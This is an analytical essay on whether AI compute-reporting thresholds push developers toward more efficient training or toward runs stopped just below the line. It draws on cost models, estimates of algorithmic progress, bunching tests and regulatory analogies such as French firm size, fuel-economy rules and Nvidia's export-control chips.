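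Many developers would rather have a better model. Suppose that each percentage increase in effective compute is worth the same amount of money, wherever the developer starts:

V = a × ln(A × C)

The constant a measures how much the developer values improvement. One more operation is worth a/C to the developer and costs p, so the developer stops when C = a/p. It therefore spends a dollars on compute however efficient its method is, as a company with a fixed budget for each model would.

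For such a company, the threshold adds nothing to the return on efficiency research. The logarithm of A × C is the logarithm of A plus the logarithm of C, so a better method adds the same amount to profit above the threshold as below it. A better method therefore doesn't affect whether crossing the threshold is worthwhile, and the difference between B(A) and B(A′) is zero.

A more efficient method can make a developer want more compute, because each operation achieves more. If V rises with the square root of effective compute, the best C grows in proportion to A. Suppose a developer would choose 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make a profit of $9 million. Doubling its efficiency raises its preferred compute to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, without a rule, its profit to $18 million. Under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a K of $1 million, the developer crosses the threshold and pays K, because stopping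 at 10²⁵ would reduce its profit by about $1.2 million. The efficiency gain is then worth $8 million to the developer instead of $9 million, so the rule slightly weakens its incentive to look for more efficient methods.

Only the first case, the company with a fixed target, supports Ball's prediction. It fits a firm that trains a model for a narrow purpose or tries to match a rival's older model. It doesn't fit the leading developers well, because training compute has grown fourfold a year. That growth alone doesn't show which of the other two cases fits them better, since larger budgets and cheaper chips could explain it even if efficiency had no effect on the demand for compute.

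### How large a run would shrink

A threshold that doesn't reward better methods may still make a developer train less. Take the company with a fixed budget, and let r be the compute it wants divided by the threshold, so that r = 1.2 means 20% above the line. If it stops at T instead, it loses some of the model's value but saves money on operations. Since a = p × r × T, the net loss from stopping is:

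p × T × (r × ln r − r + 1)

The company stops at T if this loss is smaller than K. The largest run that it would shrink therefore satisfies:

K / (p × T) = r × ln r − r + 1

For a run slightly above the threshold, the right-hand side is close to (r − 1)²/2. A company that wants to use 10% more compute than the threshold therefore loses about 0.5% of the price of a threshold-sized run by stopping at the threshold. The loss is small because the last operations in any well-planned run are worth barely more than they cost, so even a modest K can affect a fairly wide range of runs.

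The table shows, for several values of K, the largest run that would shrink. It also shows how long a developer would take to outgrow the affected range if the compute it wanted rose fivefold a year.

| Compliance cost, K | Largest run that shrinks to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to outgrow the range | Largest run that shrinks to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to outgrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.14 × 10²⁵ | 1 month | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |
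| $1 million | 1.48 × 10²⁵ | 3 months | 1.14 × 10²⁶ | 1 month |
| $10 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7½ months | 1.48 × 10²⁶ | 3 months |
| $100 million | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 16 months | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 7½ months |

If K is $1 million, a developer planning a run of 1.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cut it by about a third to stay at the European threshold. At the American threshold, the largest cut would be about an eighth. Morrison Foerster expected this response, which involves no gain in efficiency.

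These ranges depend on the price of compute. If a run costs twice as much, $20 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $200 million at 10²⁶, a K of $1 million affects runs up to 33% above the 10²⁵ threshold instead of 48%, and up to 10% above the 10²⁶ threshold instead of 14%.

They also assume that the company values the money it saves. Some research teams must spend their whole budget on one model or lose what is left. Such a team would exceed the threshold whenever it could pay K and still afford more than T operations, so it would shrink only runs that would otherwise be up to 10% above the European threshold or 1% above the American one.

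Growth in training compute limits the effect further. At fivefold growth, a developer may go from well below the threshold to well above it between one model and the next, so it might plan a run in the affected range once or never. According to Epoch AI, the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

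### When compliance costs matter more

A reporting threshold adds more to the incentive to save compute when training runs are cheap. The Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models is 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $100,000 at Clark's price. Developers above it have duties that include technical documentation. In 2021 the Commission estimated that such documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system, a different category under the Act. If it cost €30,000 for a general-purpose model, a developer with a fixed budget would shrink runs planned at up to about 85% above the threshold to avoid crossing it.

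A fixed-target developer would have an unusually strong reason to improve its method. If it needed 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and found a way to use only 10²³, it would save about $20,000 on compute and €30,000 on documentation, so the rule would more than double the savings. The final Act's basic duties for general-purpose models don't include setting up a quality management system, which The Future Society priced at about €330,000. If they did, compliance would cost several times as much as the whole run.

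Few small developers reach the higher thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues regard this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because a run that costs millions of dollars is beyond most small companies and universities. The Bureau likewise described all the companies it expected to cover as well-resourced. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is more likely to cover a medium-sized developer. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had already spent more than $10 million on one of its models, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating many more companies than it expected. A company like Mistral may have no compliance department, in which case it would have to hire outside specialists at higher rates and would face a larger K than Google for the same duties.

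The risk of leaking trade secrets could raise K far more than staff time does. Suppose a company believes that its training methods give it an advantage worth $1 billion and that reporting them creates a 1% chance of a leak. The expected loss is $10 million, ten times the cost of the paperwork. With the American threshold, such a company would shrink runs that were up to 48% above the line. The Bureau acknowledged that the information would be extremely sensitive and promised to keep it confidential under a law that prohibits publication unless the President decides that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. If a company trusted that promise, the risk of a leak would add little to K. Under SB 53 the developer has to publish its safety framework, so the addition to K depends on how much a rival could learn from that framework.

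Delay could also add to K, but only if preparing the reports held up the work, because the Bureau's proposed rule didn't require companies to wait for its approval before training or releasing a model. Such a delay could be costly. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $25 billion a year, or about $480 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, releasing it a week late would cost about $24 million. With a K of that size, companies would shrink runs that would otherwise be up to 77% above the American threshold.

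If K reached $100 million, the rule could double the return on an efficiency gain that cut a fixed-target developer's training compute from 2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If K were unlimited, no developer would exceed the threshold, so it would act as a cap.

The companies with the most valuable secrets and the highest revenue also want the largest runs, which makes them harder to deter. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* reports that several models have passed $100 million in training costs in the last year, not counting experiments. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive run now costs about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. At the prices used here, that buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed-budget developer planning such a run would gain by stopping at 10²⁶ FLOP only if compliance cost more than about $250 million, and by stopping at 10²⁵ only if it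 cost more than about $1.1 billion.

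## The commercial pressure to train efficiently and the measured trend

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has a strong reason to make training more efficient, whatever the law requires. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, call the development of efficient methods "an entire subfield with deep financial incentives". They give an example involving models far too small for any compute threshold to cover. In less than a year, researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the operations the models needed by 42%.

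Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that efficiency matters even more to small and medium-sized firms than to the leading developers. He says universities also have an obvious incentive to use compute well, as do most Chinese companies, which have limited compute because of US export controls.

### What a 10% gain is worth

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. A method that cut the operations by 10% would save about $50 million on such a run. That is 50 times the $1 million used above as a round figure for compliance costs, and five times a compliance cost of $10 million, which would allow for some delay or risk of leaks. The developer would still have to comply, because a 10% cut would leave the run well above every threshold now in force.

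The same method might make experiments cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, including final training runs, in 2024 and would spend about $9 billion in 2025. Saving 10% of the 2025 figure would be $900 million a year. Few methods would help with every experiment, so the real saving would be smaller, but it could still be hundreds of times the compliance cost.

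Compute and compliance savings are much closer in size just above the European threshold. At the low price used above, cutting a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 10% saves $1.1 million on compute and another $1 million on compliance. Compute costs therefore dominate for the largest developers, but not for every developer a threshold might affect.

### Why developers build better models instead

Training the same model with fewer operations saves a developer money, but competition gives it a reason to instead train a better model with the operations it can afford.

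So far, competition has had the greater effect on the largest runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade. It attributes this to annual increases of about 1.5-fold in compute per dollar and about 2.5-fold in hardware investment. Developers have increased their spending rather than use efficiency gains and cheaper chips to save money.

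A lead in AI capabilities doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. If a company used a better training method just to make last year's model more cheaply, it would soon be competing with free alternatives.

Another reason is that the best models still depend mostly on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. A leading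 developer that kept its training runs small would give up the largest source of its advantage.

Below the frontier, companies use better methods to train smaller models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest run by a major developer that produced a model scoring at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. The compute needed fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 2.5 × 10²¹. It started just above the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission later chose as its indicative threshold for general-purpose models, and ended far below it. The Commission's guidelines can't have caused this drop, because the data end four months before they were published. Small models are also cheaper to run for customers, so companies have a reason to keep improving them.

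### GPT-5's smaller training run

A leading developer sometimes trains a new flagship model with less compute than the last one. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation begins with post-training, all the training that follows pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, and extra post-training became far more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training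 could now match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

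Reporting rules probably didn't motivate this switch, even though it could take a developer from around the American compute threshold to around the European one. At the prices used above, Epoch's illustrative $202 million buys roughly 0.7 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and $22 million buys a tenth of that. But President Trump had rescinded the American reporting order seven months before GPT-5 came out, and California didn't enact SB 53 until the month after. The European duties began to apply only in the month of the release, when OpenAI had already made its training decisions.

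Epoch thinks OpenAI trained a smaller model for GPT-5 because that was the quickest way to a better one, but it is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside and stresses that the exact compute figures are uncertain. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also expects the drop in training compute to be temporary, and predicted that GPT-6 would take more than either model.

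### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If the rules had made developers look harder for efficient methods, the effect might be visible in the rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure that rate by choosing a level of performance and estimating how fast the compute needed to reach it falls.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, and a series of later models. They counted the operations each model needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. A model is counted as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. By 2019 the most efficient model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

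This method is transparent but sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain. The choice of target also matters. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithmic progress look small, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes progress look very large.

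Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

Error = P / (N × gᵗ)^α + Q / (D × hᵗ)^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The researchers estimate the other quantities from the data. If g is 1.5, for example, a model of a given size performs as well as one 1.5 times as large would have a year earlier. The equivalent factor for training data is h. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of g × h each year.

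The central estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review by one of the paper's authors, accepts that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and reports an argument that progress might be as much as nine times slower. It also uses updated data to give a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

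### Newer estimates

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so it is hard to track progress with them for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then measured how much capability compute adds by itself by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same training method throughout each family. They credited any further improvement in the best models to better methods and data.

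The researchers' central estimate is a factor of about six a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama family they use. The first two give four or five, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, a result they distrust. Across all three, their range is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, found much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

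These trend lines often rest on only a few models, and a single pair can produce absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of five to the twelfth power, or about 244 million. Catching up can also be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can learn from a stronger model that someone else has already trained.

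Mertens and colleagues found slower progress over nearly the same years. They estimate that methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in their data, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites separate research on the price of reaching fixed scores in science, mathematics and programming. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell about threefold a year for open-weight models, although this measures the cost of using models, not of training them.

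The table also includes two studies discussed below, which trained models specifically to measure the gains.

| Source | Method | Models or methods from | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range or variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 1.6 if AlexNet had stopped training earlier |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of text prediction | 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.8–6.3; later widened to 1.5–64 |
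| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | Expects 20 in the next year, with an 80% range of 2–200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on 809 models | 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times | About 4.4 on a mathematics test |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | Depends on the extrapolation |
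| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments | 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement from earlier studies | – | 10 times | 80% range of 2–50 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, while Epoch's guess of 10 times a year also includes post-training. No good public data exists on how much compute developers use for post-training, so the most recent gains are the hardest to measure.

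### Gains that depend on scale

The studies above mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the last decade. They compared an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, with the Transformer, the design used in almost all current language models.

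At the smallest scale, all the innovations tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about a 76-fold gain. The rate Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies about a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by looking at larger runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they added compute. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, switching to the Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller innovations brought the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the new balance made up 88% of the total on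 a logarithmic scale.

On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from a few inventions that saved more compute each year because developers trained larger models. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency might have improved only 20-fold over a decade, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than hardware improved.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and Epoch AI describes extrapolating to larger scales as heroic. But another set of small experiments also found slow progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, describes models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency improved by only 1.57 times a year. Over the period, better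 data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The researchers suggest that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well.

A company that decides to stay below a threshold keeps its training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP while its rivals' runs grow fourfold or fivefold a year. It can still adopt better data and any innovation that works equally well at every scale, but it misses the part of the measured progress that comes from larger runs.

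Figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that part. They find that the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM rises about 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. A run ten times as large would then show about 2.2 times the advantage. But a company training with 10²⁵ FLOP and one training with 10²⁶ both use Transformers, so the smaller company's method isn't worse, and the difference disappears when measured against an ordinary modern Transformer. The smaller company would lose out if someone invented another method that worked best at large scale. It might also fail to notice such a method, because the benefit could fail to show up in small tests.

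*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent. Mertens and colleagues found some sign that developers of smaller models are more efficient, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

### Whether the trend changed after the rules

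Training efficiency improved rapidly without a compute threshold. President Biden set the first one by executive order in October 2023. Hernandez and Brown's data end in 2019, and almost all the models in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues came out before the order.

Most estimates from later data are higher, but the rules may not be why. The later studies also use different tests, and several include reasoning models and other gains from post-training. The estimate from Mertens and colleagues, about 3.5 times a year, is well within the range that Ho and colleagues gave for the years before the rules.

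In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. They found that the capabilities of the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. April 2024 was about six months after the executive order. But when they ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The test also measures capability, which rises with compute as well as with efficiency. The researchers have another explanation for the faster progress, the spread of reasoning models.

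Any effect of the rules on algorithmic progress would probably be too small to detect. In the earlier example of a company just above the American threshold, the rule added about 4% to the value of a discovery. Even if every developer were in that position and algorithmic progress sped up by the same 4%, the yearly gain would rise only from 3.0 times to about 3.13 times.

If the rules raised the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3.0 times to 3.15 times, the compute needed for a given result would halve every 7.2 months instead of every 7.6. After two years, a developer would need about 9% less compute than it would have without the rules. The effect would take about seven years to reach 30%, the error the Commission allows in developers' figures for their own compute.

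The original interval from Ho and colleagues, 1.8 to 6.3, would have to be about 13 times narrower on a logarithmic scale to distinguish 3.15 from 3.0. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of models, that would take roughly 39,000 models instead of 231. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiments have a much narrower interval, but a 5% increase would still move the estimate only from 1.57 to 1.65, the top of that interval. The researchers also say the true uncertainty about the gains from better models is larger than their error bars suggest.

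More data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because nobody can observe what developers would have invented without the rules. Researchers could compare companies close to a threshold with similar companies far from it, but a difference of a few per cent between the groups would be very hard to detect because efficiency varies so much between models. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as its models at the 10th.

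### What a small extra incentive can do

The large commercial incentive and the flat measured trend don't prove that thresholds have no effect. A developer deciding whether to fund a research project compares its cost with its total benefit, so the small extra benefit of staying under a threshold can change the decision when the two are close.

Without a rule, a project that would save $50 million on compute is worth funding if it costs less than $50 million. If it would also take the training run below a threshold and save $1 million in compliance costs, it is worth funding up to $51 million. The rule changes the decision only if the project costs between $50 million and $51 million, and few projects will fall in that range.

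For the company with a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, a 10% saving is worth $1.1 million without the European rule and $2.1 million with it, so the rule could make any project that costs between those amounts worthwhile. At the San Francisco salaries that The Future Society assumed, the extra $1 million would pay for roughly three years of one employee's work. That could be enough to adopt and test a published method, but it is unlikely to pay for inventing an architecture as important as the Transformer.

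## Whether developers stay just below thresholds

Even a rule too weak to change the direction of research might lead some developers to stop training runs just below a threshold, as Morrison Foerster predicted. If enough did, there would be unusually many models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and unusually few just above. Economists call such an excess "bunching" and have measured it at legal thresholds for income, company size and fuel economy.

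No well-known study has applied the same test to AI training compute. The evidence comes from other industries, forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold, and scattered facts about individual models.

### How a bunching test works

Researchers sort cases into narrow bands by size and count the cases in each band. They fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold and extend it across the middle, which gives an estimate of how many cases each band would have held without the rule. They then calculate two differences:

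Excess below the threshold = cases observed − cases expected

Gap above the threshold = cases expected − cases observed

If developers reduced training compute to avoid the rule, the surplus of models just below the threshold should roughly equal the shortfall just above it, because each model that moved down leaves one fewer above. Suppose the curve predicts 20 models in the band below the threshold and 20 in the band above. If researchers find 26 below and 14 above, six models have probably moved. If they find 26 below and 20 above, something other than avoidance has probably added models below the threshold.

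A preference for round numbers could produce an excess of training runs near a threshold. The AI thresholds are powers of ten, and a research team might plan a run of 10²⁵ FLOP only because the figure is convenient. Researchers could check this by looking for a similar excess near 10²⁴ FLOP, where neither the EU nor California has a threshold.

The width of the gap also shows how much people will give up to avoid crossing the threshold. In the earlier model of a developer with a fixed budget, a higher compliance cost widens the gap above the threshold. Anyone who could see the gap could infer the compliance cost from its width, including the fear of leaks and delay that cost estimates leave out.

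In practice, the range just above a threshold is rarely empty. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Someone just above a bracket line could take home more money by earning less. Many taxpayers bunched just below the lines, but most of those who could have gained by moving below a line stayed above it. AI developers plan large runs carefully and would probably respond more than taxpayers do, but some may have fixed their plans before getting legal advice.

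### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and share profits with its staff. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies* (2012) that the country had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this pattern in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws' burden was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They also found that firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size. The laws hadn't made these firms more productive, but had kept some productive firms from growing past 50 employees, which raised the average.

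The same thing could mislead someone studying AI models. If a few of the best developers kept their training runs just below 10²⁵ FLOP, models trained with about that much compute would look unusually efficient even if the rule had led to no new training methods.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of French firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. An invention usually helps a firm grow, and growth is worth less to a firm that would have to take on the new duties. They estimate that the laws reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5 to 6%. The AI developer described earlier, whose better method makes it want a larger run, is in a similar position because the threshold takes away part of its reward. By contrast, an invention that let a French firm do the same work with fewer people could help it stay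 below the threshold, as a more efficient method could for a developer that needs only a fixed level of capability.

Some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) concluded in a policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, that under-reporting explains much of the excess of firms at that size. AI developers also calculate their own training compute, which determines whether a rule covers them, and the European Commission allows a 30% error. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its hardware records and 9.7 × 10²⁴ from the model's architecture could report the lower figure. If developers did this, models would bunch below the threshold without any reduction in the compute used to train them.

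### Cars at fuel-economy thresholds

The US gas guzzler tax on carmakers rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 for one rated just below that, and up to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to land on the favourable side of such steps.

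Some of these adjustments do improve fuel economy, but a car that goes from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon uses only about 0.4% less fuel. The tax gives a manufacturer a reason to make that small improvement, but no reason to go further until the car is close to another step. Carmakers can also avoid the tax by selling sport utility vehicles, which are exempt.

Japan's fuel-economy rules led carmakers to make some cars heavier. Each car had to meet a target for its weight class, and heavier classes had easier targets. A manufacturer could therefore get an easier target by adding weight to a car near the top of its class. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of vehicles on the Japanese market. Heavier cars generally burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the purpose of the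 rules.

An AI developer can likewise get below a compute threshold by improving its training method, stopping training early, or counting compute in a way that gives a lower total.

An analyst could tell the first two apart by comparing the model with others that the developer trained by the same method. The performance of such models usually rises smoothly with compute. A model from a shortened run lies lower on the same curve, while one from a better method lies above it. A model whose compute was under-counted also appears above the curve, because it performs better than the reported compute would predict. To distinguish under-counting from a better method, an auditor would need records from the chips used in training.

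The same ambiguity affects Executive Order 14110's threshold for computing clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations per second. Morrison Foerster converted this to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by taking each chip's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 989 trillion that the European Commission uses. Nvidia's higher figure applies to calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. At the lower speed, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold, so a company with 75,000 could be above or below it, depending on which speed is used. The definition also covered only machines in a single data centre, so companies could split a cluster between two sites to stay below the threshold.

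### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's response to US export controls, which Morrison Foerster cited in its prediction, is the clearest case of a technology company designing products to stay below a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly that rate. Within weeks the company was selling the A800, which had the same processing power but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's transfer rate from 900 to 400.

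The chips were existing products with only their connection speed reduced, which made them less suitable for training large models across many chips. Nvidia had scaled down its product without making it more efficient, much as a developer would if it ended a training run early.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the test based on transfer rates and tightened the limits on processing power, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. The rule didn't limit memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80. The US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use.

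Nvidia's motive is easy to establish because the A800 differs from the A100 mainly in the specification that the export rule limited. A developer's motive is harder to establish because developers don't publish the longer training runs they might have carried out. Nvidia also had far more at stake, since a developer that crosses a reporting threshold can still sell its model.

### How many models should be near each threshold

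Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Their method gives a rough version of the smooth curve needed to test for bunching below a threshold, though they weren't testing for avoidance. For the fit, they used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and developers had planned almost all of them before any threshold existed.

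They first project how much compute the world will devote to AI, with a central estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year, and assume that 30 to 40% of it will go to training models for release. They then divide this share among models of different sizes. In past data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much of the total compute. Each one also needed ten times as much, so there were about as many larger models as smaller ones.

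In each year from 2025 to 2028, their median forecast has 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run. If 15 models are spread evenly over every tenfold range, the number expected each year between a threshold T and a run r times as large is:

15 × log₁₀(r)

The table applies this to the ranges a fixed-budget developer would avoid. The last column gives the chance that nobody would have trained a model in the range that year anyway, assuming developers choose independently.

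| Threshold | Compliance cost | Range developers would avoid | Models expected there per year without the rule | Chance of none without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 million | Up to 1.48 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 | 8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 million | Up to 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 million | Up to 1.14 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 43% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 million | Up to 1.48 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 | 8% |

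If compliance cost $1 million, finding no models just above the American threshold after one year would be only weak evidence that developers were avoiding it. It would take about three years of perfect data to reduce the probability of such a gap occurring by chance to 8%. Avoidance would be easier to detect at the European threshold, partly because Epoch's database omits many models well below the frontier, so there are probably more models near 10²⁵ FLOP than it lists. If compliance cost $10 million, the effect would be visible there within a year, provided outsiders knew each model's compute accurately.

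### What the counts show

Many developers have crossed the European threshold. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's estimate that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two had used more than 10²⁶. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens more were about to pass the European threshold. So the threshold hasn't stopped the industry from training larger models, though some developers may have held back.

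Comparing later model counts with Kumar and Manning's forecast wouldn't establish whether developers stay just below thresholds. They expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with an interval of 45 to 148. If compliance cost $1 million and developers completely avoided the affected ranges for four years, the first total would fall by about 10 models and the second by three or four. Both reduced totals would still be well inside their intervals.

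A large shortfall could also have other causes. Developers might be putting more compute into answering users or running experiments, or they might have found that extra post-training was a better investment than a larger run, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules could make releasing models above the thresholds less attractive, which would make their forecast too high. But withholding a large model from Europe doesn't make its training more efficient.

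### Claude, Grok and Qwen

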